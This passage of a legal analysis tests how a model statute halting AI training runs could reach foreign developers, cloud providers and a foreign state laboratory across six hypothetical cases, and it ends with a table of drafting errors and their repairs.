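Most of the reasoning behind the first two versions rests on the Court's holdings that general words and references to foreign commerce do not overcome the presumption, and that harm in the United States does not make foreign conduct domestic. In cases 5 and 6 nothing relevant happens in the United States, so those results are close to certain. In cases 1 to 4 the result also depends on a prediction that judges would treat a training run as taking place where its chips are. That prediction is weakest in case 1 if engineers in California write the code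 and operate the Gulf machines every day.

Case 1 has the firmest result under the model clause. The ban expressly applies abroad, nationality is an accepted basis for regulation, and in *Blackmer* the Court upheld penalties on an American in France. The developer would do better to argue that the official lacked the power to issue the order.

The cloud company in case 3 is nearly as clear. The CLOUD Act's wording on data abroad is a good precedent for Congress, though not a Supreme Court holding. Chip origin alone may be enough to bind the foreign customer, but the odds are perhaps not much better than even. The link through the cloud service is safer, because the customer chose to deal with an American company.

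In case 4 the model clause needs little interpretation, although no court has considered a rule that adds up computing across borders. In case 2 the legal test is clear, but the facts are uncertain.

Almost every step in applying the clause to case 5 is a prediction. A court would have to accept that an unfinished model can substantially affect American commerce, that its developer has a sufficient nexus with the United States, and that a forecast of harm is enough. There is also an objection of principle, because *Extraterritoriality's Empire* argues that self-determination limits a state's authority to make law for people abroad, and the engineers in case 5 cannot vote in American elections. The article also cites a reply by Roger O'Keefe, who argues that such laws can help states secure public goods that cross borders.

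O'Keefe's reply is more persuasive for an AI model that could cause deaths in many countries than for a trademark. But it supports a halt that other countries could accept as protecting them too much more than one that Washington lifts whenever an American company is ahead. The model clause partly addresses this problem through its waiver and its requirement of written reasons.

The obstacle in case 6 is immunity, which the Court recently made easier for Congress to remove. Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that the Court required no "magic words" to remove a foreign state's immunity in its June decision on Exxon's Cuban property. The Court found many express indications in the Helms-Burton Act that the act was an exception to immunity in its own right. The model clause has only one such indication, its definition of "person", and a court would probably find that insufficient.

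The definition is still useful because, if the laboratory violates the ban, a foreign contractor that knowingly assists it is liable under paragraph (e)(3), and contractors do not usually have immunity. A drafter who wants the government to be able to sue the laboratory itself should say so in a separate sentence.

### Drafting errors that recur

Most of these errors are easy to miss because the statute looks complete. S. 321, Hawley's bill on AI and China, defines "United States person" by reference to a section of the criminal code that another part of the bill would create. The definition works if the whole bill passes, but if a committee removed that other part, the bill's main link to the United States would be undefined, and the gap might go unnoticed until a defendant found it.

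| Drafting error | How it shows up in litigation | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reach stated only in findings or purposes | The developer moves to dismiss, and the judge treats the finding as a fleeting reference, as in *Morrison* | State the reach in the prohibition |
| Reach stated only in a section on jurisdiction | The defendant argues that Congress gave courts a power they already had and left the ban unchanged, as in *Scoville* | Apply the ban to foreign conduct, and confer jurisdiction in a separate sentence |
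| Reach stated for the offence but not the remedy | The court agrees that the conduct was illegal but dismisses the suit, as *RJR Nabisco* requires for private injuries abroad | Apply each remedy abroad by name |
| "US person" left undefined | A company incorporated abroad and run from California claims to be foreign, and the case stalls on that question | Define the term in the act, and include the principal place of business |
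| Effects link with no threshold | The defendant argues that the link covers every large model in the world, and the judge invents a limit, as comity allowed in *Empagran* | Set a level of harm in the United States, and require a finding about the particular run |
| Compute threshold with no counting rule | The defendant counts only completed operations, or only those in the United States | Count planned operations at every site |
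| "Control" left undefined | A 49% venture and the government argue about shareholder agreements while the run continues | Combine a percentage with a test of actual control |
| Exclusive-means clause wider than the halt's reach | The defendant defeats the halt order and then uses the same act to block sanctions or export controls | Preserve other powers over conduct that the halt does not cover |
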